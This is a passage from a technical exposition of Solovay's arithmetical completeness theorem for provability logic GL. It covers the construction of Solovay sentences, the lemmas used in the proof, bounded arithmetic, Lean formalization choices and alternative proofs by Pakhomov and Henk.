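and the same holds for any finite number of formulas. Becker and Sierra Miranda call this property uniform diagonalization and include it in their definition of an arithmetical theory. The proof extends the one for a single sentence. Let sub(a; b, c) be the code that results from putting the numerals for b and c into the formula with code a. Let Dᵢ(x, y) express that θᵢ holds of sub(x; x, y) and sub(y; x, y), and let t₁ and t₂ be the codes of D₁ and D₂. Then Fᵢ is the sentence Dᵢ(t₁, t₂), because sub(t₁; t₁, t₂) is the code of F₁ and sub(t₂; t₁, t₂) is the code of F₂.

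The other version allows parameters. For every formula θ(x, y) there is a formula F(y), still with y free, such that IΣ₁ proves

∀y (F(y) ↔ θ(⌜F⌝, y))

Here the substitution replaces only x and leaves y unchanged, so a single formula can describe all the worlds, with the world's number as its parameter.

Self-reference alone does not produce the sentences that completeness requires. If the equation for a fixed point uses only □ and the propositional connectives, then GL can solve it. More exactly, suppose every occurrence of p in a modal formula A(p) lies inside a box. The fixed-point theorem for GL states that there is a formula D without p, built from the other variables of A, such that GL proves D ↔ A(D), and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Saitou and Noguchi have formalized this too. Some well-known cases:

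| Equation | Solution |
|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p (Gödel's sentence) | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p (Henkin's sentence) | ⊤ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) (the sentence L above, with q for A) | □q → q |

Gödel's sentence is thus equivalent to Con(T), which is not self-referential. The same elimination works for sentences that refer to one another. For example, if F₁ ↔ □F₂ and F₂ ↔ ¬□F₁, then F₁ is equivalent to □⊥ and F₂ to ¬□□⊥.

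Formulas without variables, such as these, have the same truth value at any two worlds of the same rank. In the three-world countermodel for □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q), worlds 2 and 3 both have rank 0, yet p must be true at one and false at the other. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) concludes that modal fixed points of this kind cannot suffice for Solovay's theorem. The formulas θᵢ must use something that arithmetic can express and the modal language cannot, such as which of two proofs has the smaller code.

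### Proving the laws once or for one predicate

The proofs of Löb's theorem and soundness use nothing about Prov_T except D1 to D3 and fixed points. A formalizer can therefore prove both results for any predicate with these properties, or work with the concrete formula throughout.

Saitou and Noguchi chose the abstract route, as Popescu and Traytel had done in Isabelle. In the Lean code, the definition of a provability predicate requires only D1, while D2, D3 and the existence of fixed points are separate assumptions that a theorem can list as needed:

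```
D2 {σ τ : Sentence L} : T₀ ⊢ B (σ → τ) → B σ → B τ
D3 {σ : Sentence L}   : T₀ ⊢ B σ → B (B σ)
```

Here T₀ is the base theory and B is the predicate. Löb's theorem for T followed immediately from the proof that the standard predicate meets the assumptions. The abstract layer keeps the huge formula for provability out of the logical arguments, and a change in the coding affects only the proofs of the assumptions.

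The abstraction deals with one sentence at a time, so it has no natural place for an operation on codes. Saitou and Noguchi encountered this limit with Jeroslow's form of the second incompleteness theorem, where consistency means that no sentence is both provable and refutable. This quantifies over all codes and seems to need a function from the code of σ to the code of ¬σ. They avoided the function by introducing a second abstract predicate, for refutability. Solovay's construction also needs a law stronger than D3, namely provable Σ₁-completeness for sentences that compare proofs. Becker and Sierra Miranda included the stronger law in their definition of a provability predicate. This seems the better interface for formalizing Solovay's theorem, since one proves the stronger law anyway to get D3.

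Janis Bailitis formalized Löb's theorem in Isabelle on top of Paulson's development, which supplies a concrete provability predicate. In the Rocq version, described in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis 2024), Church's thesis supplies only what Bailitis and colleagues call an external provability predicate, a formula for which T ⊢ σ if and only if T ⊢ □σ. That is enough for the first incompleteness theorem but not for Löb's theorem. Mostowski, and later Bezboruah and Shepherdson, found external predicates for which the second incompleteness theorem fails, so Löb's theorem also fails for them.

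### How weak the base theory can be

Becker and Sierra Miranda work over elementary arithmetic instead of IΣ₁. Elementary arithmetic has induction only for bounded formulas, and "V contains a derivation" has an unbounded quantifier, so the inductions in steps 1 and 4 above cannot be used as they stand.

The remedy is to bound the size of the derivation in advance. Berarducci and Verbrugge (1993), in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic*, sketch an argument that, for each bounded formula, the code of the derivation stays below an exponential expression in the parameters. With this bound, the inductions concern bounded formulas, and the derivations exist because elementary arithmetic proves that exponentials exist. The rest of Solovay's proof also works. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) states the theorem for any Σ₁-sound theory that interprets elementary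 arithmetic, meaning that the theory proves the axioms of elementary arithmetic once they are translated into its own language.

For PA, a formalizer gains nothing from the weaker base, and the estimates would add work to every step. Verbrugge and Visser (1994), in *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic*, even see the theorem's generality as in some sense a weakness. Nearly all theories have the same provability logic, so it reveals little about how they differ.

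### Bounded arithmetic

The theorem might fail for theories that do not prove that 2ˣ always exists, such as IΔ₀ + Ω₁ and Buss's S¹₂. In both, functions can increase the number of digits of their input only polynomially. A number with n digits can be squared or raised to the power n, but there may be no number with 2ⁿ digits.

GL is still sound for these theories. Buss proved a restricted form of provable Σ₁-completeness in S¹₂, for formulas that define NP properties, where a positive answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. An example is "σ has a proof with code below b", with the proof as the certificate. This restricted form is enough for D3. The argument requires shorter numerals, which build a number from its binary digits. The numeral for a million then uses about 20 doublings instead of a sum of a million ones.

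Nobody knows whether completeness holds. Solovay's construction uses sentences of the form "A has a proof, and no smaller number codes a proof of B". The second part is easy to refute with a single counterexample, but confirming it seems to require checking all the smaller numbers, and there are exponentially many. Properties of this type, whose negations are in NP, form the class co-NP.

Verbrugge and Visser made this obstacle precise. They proved that if NP ≠ co-NP, which most complexity theorists believe, then IΔ₀ + Ω₁ does not prove Σ₁-completeness for such comparisons when A and B are variables. A theory of this kind can prove that something exists only if it has polynomial length, so a proof of completeness would supply short proofs for all true comparisons. Because "no number below a codes a proof of b" is as hard as any co-NP property, every co-NP property would then have short certificates.

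This does not refute Solovay's theorem for bounded arithmetic. Berarducci and Verbrugge point out that the construction needs completeness only for particular sentences without variables. The complexity argument leaves open whether completeness holds for those sentences, though they consider it unlikely. The theorem might also have a proof that avoids Σ₁-completeness, and they explored this possibility by asking which finite trees can be copied by sentences of IΔ₀ + Ω₁. If all of them can, the provability logic of IΔ₀ + Ω₁ is GL.

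The most direct adaptation of Solovay's proof works only for trees without branching, so it fails even for the three-world model. Verbrugge handled this case using a principle due to Švejdar, which follows from the small reflection principle in Verbrugge and Visser's title. Small reflection says that for every number x, the theory proves that if A has a proof with code at most x, then A is true. Berarducci and Verbrugge extended the method to all trees in which each branching point, except possibly the root, has at most one immediate successor that is not a leaf. So no modal formula that fails at the root of such a tree is a law for IΔ₀ + Ω₁. They also showed that these trees do not determine the logic completely. If the provability logic is the logic of some class of finite trees, then every binary tree embeds in a member of that class.

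The 2020 paper on restricted realizations still calls the provability logic of these theories a long-standing open question. In September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi listed as open whether S¹₂ proves Σ₁-completeness, so a formalization of the derivability conditions for S¹₂ would have to use Buss's sharper theorem.

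## Building the Solovay sentences

To prove the completeness half of Solovay's theorem, we still need a realization. We have a finite GL-model with a root at which A is false, and a provability predicate that obeys the laws of GL. Solovay connected the two with arithmetical sentences that behave like the model's worlds.

The MIT lecture notes compare the plan to finding a propositional formula with a given truth table, where we describe each line of the table by a conjunction and join the descriptions of the "true" lines with "or". Here each world i gets a sentence Sᵢ, and a variable p becomes the disjunction of the Sᵢ for the worlds i where p is true. This is harder because Sᵢ must also reflect which worlds are accessible from i, and it can do so only through provability.

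### A function that moves when it meets a proof

As in the laws of provability, □ stands for provability in T, where T is PA or another suitable extension of IΣ₁. We number the worlds of the countermodel 1, …, n, with the root as world 1, and add a world 0 from which all the others are accessible. World 0 corresponds to the actual natural numbers, and the others to possibilities that T does not rule out.

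The function h assigns a world to every number, by these rules:

- h(0) = 0.
- If m codes a T-proof of ¬Sⱼ for some world j accessible from h(m), then h(m + 1) = j.
- Otherwise h(m + 1) = h(m).

The sentence Sⱼ says that j is the limit of h, meaning that h(m) = j for all m from some point on. The function h moves to a world only when it reaches a proof that it will not stay there. Noguchi's Japanese study notes *Solovayの算術的完全性定理* ("Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem") compare h to a traveller who enters a country only after obtaining a proof of not settling in it.

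For PA, this rule means that h never moves. There are only finitely many worlds and h cannot return to one it has left, so it must eventually stay at one. If it stayed at a world j other than 0, it would have moved there because of a PA-proof of ¬Sⱼ. But Sⱼ would then be true, and PA proves no false sentences. As *The Σ₁ Provability Logic of HA* (2014) points out, h is therefore constant, but PA cannot prove this. In some nonstandard models of PA, h does move, and the countermodel determines where it can go.

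### Removing the circularity

The definition of h mentions the sentences Sⱼ, and the sentences Sⱼ mention h. The diagonal lemma with parameters takes care of this:

1. For any formula φ(x), let z be its code. Define a function h_z by the three rules above, with φ(j) in place of Sⱼ. There is nothing circular here, because z is just an input.
2. Let θ(z, x) be a formula expressing that x is the limit of h_z.
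3. The diagonal lemma gives a formula σ(x) such that IΣ₁ proves ∀x (σ(x) ↔ θ(⌜σ⌝, x)).
4. Let Sⱼ be the sentence σ(j), with the numeral for j in place of x, and let h be the function h_z for z = ⌜σ⌝.

Now h moves in response to proofs of exactly the sentences ¬Sⱼ, and IΣ₁ proves that Sⱼ holds if and only if j is the limit of h.

### The four lemmas

The rest of the proof uses only these facts about the sentences:

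- **L1:** exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ holds.
- **L2:** if i ≺ j, then Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ.
- **L3:** if i ≥ 1, then Sᵢ → □(the disjunction of all Sⱼ with i ≺ j).
- **L4:** S₀ is true.

IΣ₁ proves L1, L2 and L3, so T proves them too, whether or not T is sound. L4 is different. By L2, S₀ implies that T does not prove ¬S₁, and hence that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove S₀.

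*Proof of L1.* We first show that, for every world i, IΣ₁ proves that if h reaches i, then its limit is i or a world accessible from i. This is clear if no world is accessible from i, since h can then never leave i. Otherwise, suppose we have already shown it for all worlds accessible from i. If h reaches i, then it either stays there forever or moves to some j with i ≺ j. In the second case, its limit is j or a world accessible from j, so by transitivity the limit is accessible from i.

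Since h starts at 0, it has a limit, so at least one Sᵢ holds. No two of them can both hold, because h would then have two different values from some point on.

*Proof of L2.* Suppose that i is the limit of h, that i ≺ j, and that T proves ¬Sⱼ. Every provable sentence has proofs with arbitrarily large codes, because we can always add superfluous steps. So some proof of ¬Sⱼ has a code m beyond the point where h settles at i. But then h(m + 1) = j, which contradicts the assumption that i is the limit.

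*Proof of L3.* Suppose that i is the limit of h and i ≥ 1. We combine two facts.

1. Since h reaches i, T proves that it does. "Some m has h(m) = i" is a Σ₁ sentence, so this is an instance of provable Σ₁-completeness. By the claim in the proof of L1, T then also proves that the limit is i or a world accessible from i.
2. Since h started at 0, it must have moved to i at some point, and it did so on meeting a proof of ¬Sᵢ. So T proves that the limit is not i.

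Together, these show that T proves the limit is a world accessible from i. If no world is accessible from i, the disjunction is empty and counts as ⊥, so L3 becomes Sᵢ → □⊥.

The second step explains why L3 leaves out world 0. The function starts at 0, before any proof of ¬S₀ has appeared.

*Proof of L4.* We have already shown that h stays at 0 for PA, using the fact that ¬Sⱼ is true if PA proves it. But ¬Sⱼ is not in general Σ₁, so we need another argument for a theory that is only Σ₁-sound. The MIT notes give one. Suppose the limit is some i ≥ 1. By L3, T proves that the limit is a world accessible from i, and so that h reaches such a world. The statement that h reaches such a world is Σ₁, so it is true by Σ₁-soundness. But h cannot return to i after reaching a world accessible from i, which contradicts the assumption that i is its limit.

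### The truth lemma

The realization f assigns to each variable p the disjunction of the sentences Sᵢ for the worlds i ≥ 1 at which p is true (or ⊥ if there are none). As before, f(B) is the arithmetical translation of a modal formula B. The truth lemma states that, for every world i ≥ 1 and every modal formula B:

- if B is true at i, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → f(B);
- if B is false at i, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬f(B).

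The proof is by induction on the structure of B, for all worlds at once.

If B is a variable that is true at i, then Sᵢ is a disjunct of f(B), so Sᵢ implies f(B). If B is a variable that is false at i, then every disjunct of f(B) is some Sⱼ with j ≠ i. Sᵢ implies the negation of each of these by L1, so it implies ¬f(B). The cases for ⊥ and → require only propositional logic.

Now let B be □C, and suppose first that it is true at i.

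1. C is true at every j with i ≺ j, so by the induction hypothesis T proves Sⱼ → f(C) for each of them.
2. The disjunction of these Sⱼ therefore implies f(C) in T.
3. By D1 and D2, if that disjunction is provable, so is f(C), and T proves this.
4. By L3, Sᵢ implies that the disjunction is provable. So T ⊢ Sᵢ → □f(C).

Suppose instead that □C is false at i.

1. C is false at some j with i ≺ j, so T proves Sⱼ → ¬f(C), and hence f(C) → ¬Sⱼ.
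2. By D1 and D2, T proves □f(C) → □¬Sⱼ.
3. By L2, Sᵢ implies ¬□¬Sⱼ. So T ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬□f(C).

Since f(□C) is □f(C), this completes the induction.

Completeness now follows. A is false at world 1, so T proves S₁ → ¬f(A). Suppose that T also proved f(A). Then T would prove ¬S₁. But S₀ is true by L4, and by L2, S₀ implies that T does not prove ¬S₁. So T does not prove f(A).

The truth lemma uses D1, D2 and the lemmas about the Solovay sentences, but not how the sentences were constructed. Noguchi therefore lists these lemmas as "Solovay conditions" in a second set of notes, *GLの算術的完全性定理の証明* ("Proof of the arithmetical completeness theorem for GL"), and Becker and Sierra Miranda organize their proof the same way. This division also suits a formalization, because one can check the truth lemma before constructing any sentences. Noguchi remarks that D3 does not seem to be needed until one constructs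 the sentences.

### The running example completed

The formula □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) is false at world 1 of the three-world model. There p is true only at world 2 and q only at world 3, so f(p) is S₂ and f(q) is S₃. The realization of the whole formula is

□(S₂ ∨ S₃) → (□S₂ ∨ □S₃)

Let T be PA. To see that S₁ contradicts this sentence, assume S₁ and reason inside PA:

1. By L3, PA proves S₂ ∨ S₃.
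2. By L2, PA does not prove ¬S₃. But S₂ implies ¬S₃ by L1, so PA does not prove S₂ either.
3. In the same way, PA does not prove ¬S₂, and so it does not prove S₃.

If PA proved the realization, it would therefore prove ¬S₁, and h would move from 0 to 1 when it reached the proof. Since h never moves, PA does not prove the realization.

In this small model we can also find out what the four sentences amount to. PA proves each of these equivalences:

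| Sentence | Equivalent to |
|---|---|
| S₀ | ¬□□⊥ |
| S₁ | □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ |
| S₂ | ¬S₂ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬S₃ |
| S₃ | ¬S₃ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬S₂ |

The last two lines follow from the rules for h. Worlds 2 and 3 are both accessible from 0 and from 1, so h ends up at whichever it is sent to first. Only the comparison of proofs distinguishes the two worlds.

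The disjunction S₂ ∨ S₃ is equivalent to □⊥. Each disjunct implies □⊥ by L3, because no world is accessible from 2 or 3. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves both ¬S₂ and ¬S₃, so h must go to 2 or 3.

L2 gives S₁ → ¬□⊥, and L3 gives S₁ → □(S₂ ∨ S₃), which amounts to S₁ → □□⊥. The sentence S₀ implies ¬□¬S₁, and □⊥ implies ¬S₁, so S₀ also implies ¬□□⊥. The four descriptions exclude one another, and one of the four sentences must hold, so the converse implications also hold.

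These equivalences allow an independent check of the result. The realization is true at worlds 2 and 3 and false at world 1. It also holds under S₀, because its premise □(S₂ ∨ S₃) is then false. PA therefore proves that the realization is equivalent to ¬S₁, which is □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it proves □⊥. PA does not prove □⊥, because □⊥ is a false Σ₁ sentence. The realization is still true, since S₀ is true.

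### Where soundness enters

Soundness enters the proof only through L4, and a weaker condition is enough. Let r be the height of the countermodel before we add world 0. IΣ₁ proves the general form of the first line in the table:

S₀ ↔ ¬□ʳ⁺¹⊥

World 0 has rank r + 1, and applying L2 along a longest chain from 0 gives the implication from left to right. In the other direction, □ʳ⁺¹⊥ is true at all the worlds 1, …, n, so by the truth lemma each of S₁, …, Sₙ implies it. So if it is false, S₁, …, Sₙ are all false and S₀ must be true.

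The sentence □ʳ⁺¹⊥ is true exactly when T proves □ʳ⊥. So S₀ is true exactly when T has greater height than the countermodel. This condition holds automatically for PA and any other theory of height ω. For a theory of finite height, the countermodel is already required to satisfy it, so the same construction proves Visser's theorem for theories of any height.

Noguchi's notes on the proof do not use the truth of S₀, which is convenient in a proof assistant because it removes the standard model from the argument. Suppose T proves f(A). Then T proves ¬S₁, so it proves □¬S₁ by D1 and ¬S₀ by L2. By L1, T proves that one of the remaining sentences holds. Noguchi concludes from this that T proves □ʳ⁺¹⊥, which a Σ₁-sound theory does not.

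For theories of finite height, this conclusion is too weak, because a theory of height r + 1 does prove □ʳ⁺¹⊥. We need to use ¬S₁ again. With both S₀ and S₁ excluded, the remaining worlds all have rank below r, so T proves □ʳ⊥. This contradicts the assumption that T has height greater than r.

The notes also contain a small error that a proof assistant would catch. They define the depth of a world by its *shortest* chain of steps, but □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ is guaranteed to be true at worlds of depth k only if depth is defined by the longest chain. The Lean definition of rank uses the longest chain.

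### World 0 and Solovay's second theorem

World 0 plays a larger role in the theorem about S, the logic of the true principles of provability. Suppose S does not prove A, and all theorems of T are true. By the reduction of S to GL, there is a countermodel whose root, world 1, makes A false and □B → B true for every subformula □B of A. The MIT notes make the same variables true at world 0 as at world 1, so S₀ now occurs in f(p) whenever p is true at world 1. Every subformula of A then has the same truth value at 0 as at 1.

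For subformulas of A, the truth lemma extends to world 0. The only new case is a formula □B that is true at 0, since L3 is not available there. In this case B is true at worlds 1, …, n, and also at 0, because it has the same value there as at 1. T therefore proves Sᵢ → f(B) for every i from 0 to n. By L1 one of the Sᵢ must hold, so T proves f(B), and by D1 it proves □f(B).

Since A is false at 0, T proves S₀ → ¬f(A). T is sound, so this implication is true. S₀ is also true, so f(A) is false.

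### What a proof assistant requires

The argument above is about as detailed as a textbook proof, but it still omits many details. Research papers often omit more. The 2013 paper *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles*, for instance, uses a family of functions like h that depend on proofs about one another's limits. It leaves their joint definition to "standard methods" and calls it easy to see that the first one has a limit. For h, a formalizer has to supply at least the following.

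IΣ₁ must prove that h(m) has exactly one value for every m, including nonstandard m. The step from h(m) to h(m + 1) depends on whether m codes a certain proof, which is a Δ₁ condition, so the general theorem on recursion in IΣ₁ applies. The definition of h_z also needs a function that computes the code of ¬φ(j) from j and the code of φ.

**Each proof sends h to at most one world.** If the same number could code proofs of both ¬S₂ and ¬S₃, the second rule would not determine a value. This can happen in codings where a proof counts as a proof of every line in it. Becker and Sierra Miranda repair such a coding by counting 2^q · 3^x as a proof of x if q was a proof of x in the old sense. In the Lean coding, the code of a derivation already includes what it establishes. The sentences ¬S₂ and ¬S₃ must also be syntactically different.

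**The function converges.** The proof of L1 uses induction on the worlds. This induction takes place outside arithmetic because the number of worlds is a standard finite number. Within IΣ₁, each step uses the least number principle to find the first point at which h leaves a world. The MIT notes make this easier by numbering the worlds so that i < j whenever i ≺ j. Then h never decreases, and its limit is its greatest value. To prove that a greatest value exists, it is enough to consider whether h reaches n, then n − 1, and so on down to 0.

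**Proofs can be padded.** L2 requires that IΣ₁ prove that every provable sentence has proofs with arbitrarily large codes. On paper, a parenthetical remark is enough. A formalization needs a lemma about the coded proof system, whose proof must construct a superfluous step and show that adding it increases the code.

The second fact in the proof of L3 requires finding, given h(m) = i, the earlier stage at which h moved to i. This again uses the least number principle inside IΣ₁.

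None of this is deep, but it must all hold in every model of IΣ₁, so the values of h at nonstandard numbers matter as much as those at standard numbers.

### Doing without the function

George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability* (1993) gives the classical proof, which uses the function h. De Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna's *On the Proof of Solovay's Theorem* (1991) removes the function and works with the sentences directly. Becker and Sierra Miranda build their sentences in a similar way, expressly to avoid defining a self-referential function.

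This construction requires the countermodel to be a tree, so that each world except the root has exactly one immediate predecessor. World 0 becomes the new root, with world 1 directly above it. Each world i now has two sentences, Rᵢ and Sᵢ. If we imagine a path that climbs the tree one step at a time, Rᵢ corresponds to the path passing through i, and Sᵢ corresponds to the path ending there.

- R₀ is ⊤.
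- If k is the immediate predecessor of i, then Rᵢ is the conjunction of Rₖ, □¬Sᵢ, and, for each other immediate successor j of k, the statement that ¬Sᵢ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬Sⱼ.
- Sᵢ is equivalent to the conjunction of Rᵢ and ¬□¬Sⱼ for all immediate successors j of i.

The diagonal lemma for several sentences produces S₀, …, Sₙ all at once. In the running example, the equivalences are:

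- S₀ ↔ ¬□¬S₁
- S₁ ↔ □¬S₁ ∧ ¬□¬S₂ ∧ ¬□¬S₃
- S₂ ↔ □¬S₁ ∧ (¬S₂ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬S₃)
- S₃ ↔ □¬S₁ ∧ (¬S₃ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬S₂)

Some of the lemmas now hold almost by definition. L2 is part of the definition of Sᵢ when j is an immediate successor of i. For a world k further up, with i ≺ j ≺ k, if ¬Sₖ were provable, then by D3 it would be provable that ¬Sₖ is provable. Since Sⱼ implies that ¬Sₖ is not provable, ¬Sⱼ would then be provable, but Sᵢ implies that it is not.

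L1 uses the fact that if at least one of finitely many different sentences is provable, then exactly one of them has the proof with the smallest code. So if the path passes through i and does not end there, it continues to exactly one immediate successor. Induction from the leaves down then shows that Rᵢ implies Sᵢ or some Sⱼ with i ≺ j, just as in the proof with h. Sᵢ and Sⱼ exclude each other when i and j are different. If i and j lie on different branches, their paths would need different first proofs at the fork. If j lies above i, the path to j would need a proof that Sᵢ rules out. L3 again follows from provable Σ₁-completeness, because Rᵢ is equivalent to a Σ₁ sentence.

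| | With h | Without h |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | one formula with a parameter | several sentences at once |
| Countermodel | rooted | a tree |
| Recursion and convergence | needed | not needed |
| Padding of proofs | needed | not needed |
| One conclusion per proof | needed | needed |
| Provable Σ₁-completeness | for "h reaches i" | for Rᵢ |

The version without h looks like less work for a formalizer who already has the diagonal lemma for several sentences. It replaces a recursive function and its limit with a finite list of formulas, and it needs only the least number principle for bounded formulas, which elementary arithmetic proves. It does require a proof that GL is complete for trees, which unraveling provides. Becker and Sierra Miranda note that allowing worlds with several immediate predecessors is also possible but makes the proofs harder.

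The function-free construction still uses Solovay's idea. Pakhomov's *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) describes it as emulating the original construction with individual self-referential sentences.

### The variant in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi state that arithmetical completeness needs both generalized diagonal lemmas, although the classical proof uses only the one with parameters. They also require completeness for trees, which the classical proof does not need. Both points suggest that the Lean proof follows de Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna, even though Noguchi's own study notes set out the classical function. This is an inference, because the paper describes the step in a single sentence, as an embedding of a rooted finite GL-model of suitable height using Solovay sentences. Settling the question requires checking how the Lean source defines those sentences.

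## Other proofs of the theorem that a formalizer could choose

In 2009, J. Shipman asked on a foundations of mathematics mailing list which important theorems have essentially only one proof, and G. Sambin suggested Solovay's theorem. Every proof known at the time used self-referential sentences to copy a finite model, with or without the function h. Later, Pakhomov removed the self-reference from the sentences, Henk replaced the truth lemma with a comparison between two structures, and Becker and Sierra Miranda avoided modal models.

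### Pakhomov's explicit sentences

The running example, □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q), fails at world 1 of a model in which worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from 1. In the classical proof, S₂ and S₃ differ only in which of two self-referential sentences PA refutes first. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* instead distinguishes the worlds by the size of a proof of ⊥.

The measure of size is the function log\*. It is defined using the tower numbers 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536, …, where each number after the first is 2 to the power of the one before. The value log\*(x) is the position, counted from 0, of the largest tower number that is at most x. This function grows extremely slowly. It is 4 for every x from 16 to 65535, and 5 from there until x reaches 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

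For the three-world model, Pakhomov's sentences F₁, F₂ and F₃ compare with Solovay's as follows:

| World | Solovay's sentence is equivalent to | Pakhomov's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| 2 | ¬S₂ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬S₃ | PA proves ⊥, and log\* of the smallest proof is even |
| 3 | ¬S₃ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬S₂ | PA proves ⊥, and log\* of the smallest proof is odd |

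None of the sentences in the last column refers to itself. It is clear that F₂ and F₃ exclude each other, and that one of them holds if PA is inconsistent. The hard part is the counterpart of L2: PA must prove that if PA is consistent, then F₂ and F₃ are each consistent with PA. The argument builds models:

1. If PA is consistent, it has a nonstandard model M.
2. Choose a nonstandard u in M such that u + 1 is a tower number and M contains no proof of ⊥ below 2^(2^u).
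3. The Injecting Inconsistencies Theorem gives another model N of PA. It agrees with M up to u, but in N there is a proof of ⊥, and the smallest one, d, lies between 2^(u+1) and 2^(2^u).
4. Because u + 1 is a tower number, log\*(d) is exactly one more than log\*(u + 1). By choosing a tower number at an odd or an even position, we can make N satisfy F₂ or F₃.

This explains the odd choice of log\*. The theorem controls the size of d only roughly, and log\* ignores differences of that order.

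The general construction moves up a tree from the root. Let a be a world of rank k with immediate successors b₀, …, bₙ, numbered so that bₙ has rank k − 1. If □ᵏ⊥ is true, the theory PA + ¬□ᵏ⁻¹⊥ is inconsistent. Let x be its smallest proof of ⊥, and let i be the remainder of log\*(x) on division by n + 1. If i < n and PA + ¬□ᵐ⊥, where m is the rank of bᵢ, also has a proof of ⊥ below 2^(2^x), the construction moves to bᵢ. Otherwise it moves to bₙ. The condition on the second proof matters when a has successors of different ranks, because moving to a leaf is only right if PA itself is inconsistent. The sentence for a world of rank k states that these choices lead from the root to that world and that □ᵏ⊥ is false.

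The truth lemma now holds in PA + □ʳ⁺¹⊥, where r is the height of the model, so the proof needs no world 0. The sentence for the root is equivalent to ¬□ʳ⊥, which is consistent with □ʳ⁺¹⊥ by the second incompleteness theorem for PA + ¬□ʳ⊥. A is false at the root, so PA does not prove f(A).

The arithmetical sentences Pakhomov constructs are not self-referential, but the proof still relies on self-reference. Pakhomov points out that it uses the second incompleteness theorem, and also Pudlák's results on the length of consistency proofs, which depend on the diagonal lemma.

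For a formalizer, the main difficulty is that the four steps above must take place inside PA. Pakhomov carries them out in ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as PA and in which countable models can be treated as sets. This requires proving two theorems in ACA₀: the Injecting Inconsistencies Theorem, in the version of Verbrugge and Visser, and the Omitting Types Theorem, a standard tool for building models that avoid certain kinds of elements. The Lean development avoids writing derivations in arithmetic by using models defined directly in Lean. Pakhomov's proof would need models defined inside arithmetic, so the formalizer would again have to reason within a formal theory that is itself formalized in Lean.

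The proof also depends on how expressions are coded. Pakhomov codes them as binary strings, so a code has about as many digits as the expression has symbols. In the Lean coding, a derivation contains a set of formulas, and a set that contains the formula with code p has a code of at least 2ᵖ. The size estimates would not carry over to such codes. For theories stronger than PA, Pakhomov suggests replacing the proof predicate with another that gives an equivalent provability predicate, and the Lean coding would probably need the same replacement.

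All this would replace the diagonal lemma, which is one of the easier parts of the classical proof. The result would also be less general, because Pakhomov's theorem concerns PA. Pakhomov conjectures that sentences of this kind work for all finitely axiomatizable extensions of a theory with bounded induction and exponentiation, but it is unclear whether theories weaker than PA can prove the form of the Omitting Types Theorem that the argument uses.

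### Henk's structure of models of arithmetic

In a modal model, □B is a claim about all accessible worlds, while in arithmetic it is the claim that some proof exists. Henk (2014), in *Kripke Models Built from Models of Arithmetic*, brings the two readings together by treating whole models of PA as worlds. This needs an accessibility relation with the following property, for every model M and every sentence σ:

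Prov(⌜σ⌝) is true in M if and only if σ is true in every model accessible from M.

We cannot call N accessible from M whenever M can define N, in the sense that formulas evaluated in M pick out the elements of N and its operations. Every model can define itself, so every model would be accessible from itself. In a model where Prov(⌜⊥⌝) is true, ⊥ would have to be true as well, which is impossible.

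Henk therefore also requires M to have a truth predicate for N. This is a formula that obeys the usual rules for truth (a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not, and so on) for everything that M counts as a sentence, including sentences of nonstandard length. It must also hold of everything that M counts as an axiom of PA. Both directions of the property follow:

- Suppose that Prov(⌜σ⌝) is true in M. All axioms are true according to the truth predicate, and the rules of logic preserve truth. By induction inside M on the length of the proof, σ is true in N.
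- Suppose that Prov(⌜σ⌝) is false in M. Then PA + ¬σ is consistent according to M. The usual proof of the completeness theorem for first-order logic, carried out inside M, constructs a model of PA + ¬σ together with its truth predicate.

The clause about nonstandard axioms is necessary. Henk's earlier report, *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* (2011), gives an example based on work by Feferman. In it, an unusual definition of the axioms of PA picks out the right sentences, but PA proves its own consistency under that definition. The same construction gives PA an internal model with a truth predicate that satisfies every clause except this one.

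To match a finite GL-model with this structure, Henk pairs world i with every model of PA in which the Solovay sentence Sᵢ is true. The pairing is a bisimulation:

- **Variables.** By L1, no Sⱼ other than Sᵢ is true in M, so f(p) is true in M exactly when p is true at i.
- **From the finite model to arithmetic.** If i ≺ j, then by L2 the sentence ¬Prov(⌜¬Sⱼ⌝) is true in M. So Sⱼ is true in some accessible model, which is paired with j.
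- **From arithmetic to the finite model.** By L3, M makes it provable that some Sⱼ with i ≺ j holds. So every model accessible from M is paired with such a j.

Paired worlds agree on all modal formulas. Since A is false at world 1 and S₁ is consistent with PA, f(A) is false in some model of PA. Therefore PA does not prove f(A).

The structure of all models of PA is not a GL-model because it contains infinite chains. These arise from infinite sequences of consistent theories in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. One of Henk's three variants of the accessibility relation lets the truth predicate lie outside the language of M, and under this variant the standard model is accessible from itself. Löb's axiom still holds whenever the truth values of the variables come from arithmetical sentences, since PA proves all those instances.

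Henk says that this is not a new proof. It uses the Solovay sentences unchanged, and the steps of the bisimulation correspond one to one with those of the truth lemma. The 2011 report calls Solovay's version technically simpler but the bisimulation version more intuitive, partly because Solovay's has to appeal to the soundness of PA. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the bisimulation version still uses the truth of S₀ to show that S₁ is consistent with PA.

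In a proof assistant, Henk's version would require truth predicates and a completeness theorem proved inside arithmetic, in place of a short induction on modal formulas. The standard proof of that completeness theorem uses induction for Σ₂ formulas, so the result would cover only theories that extend IΣ₂, rather than all those that extend IΣ₁.

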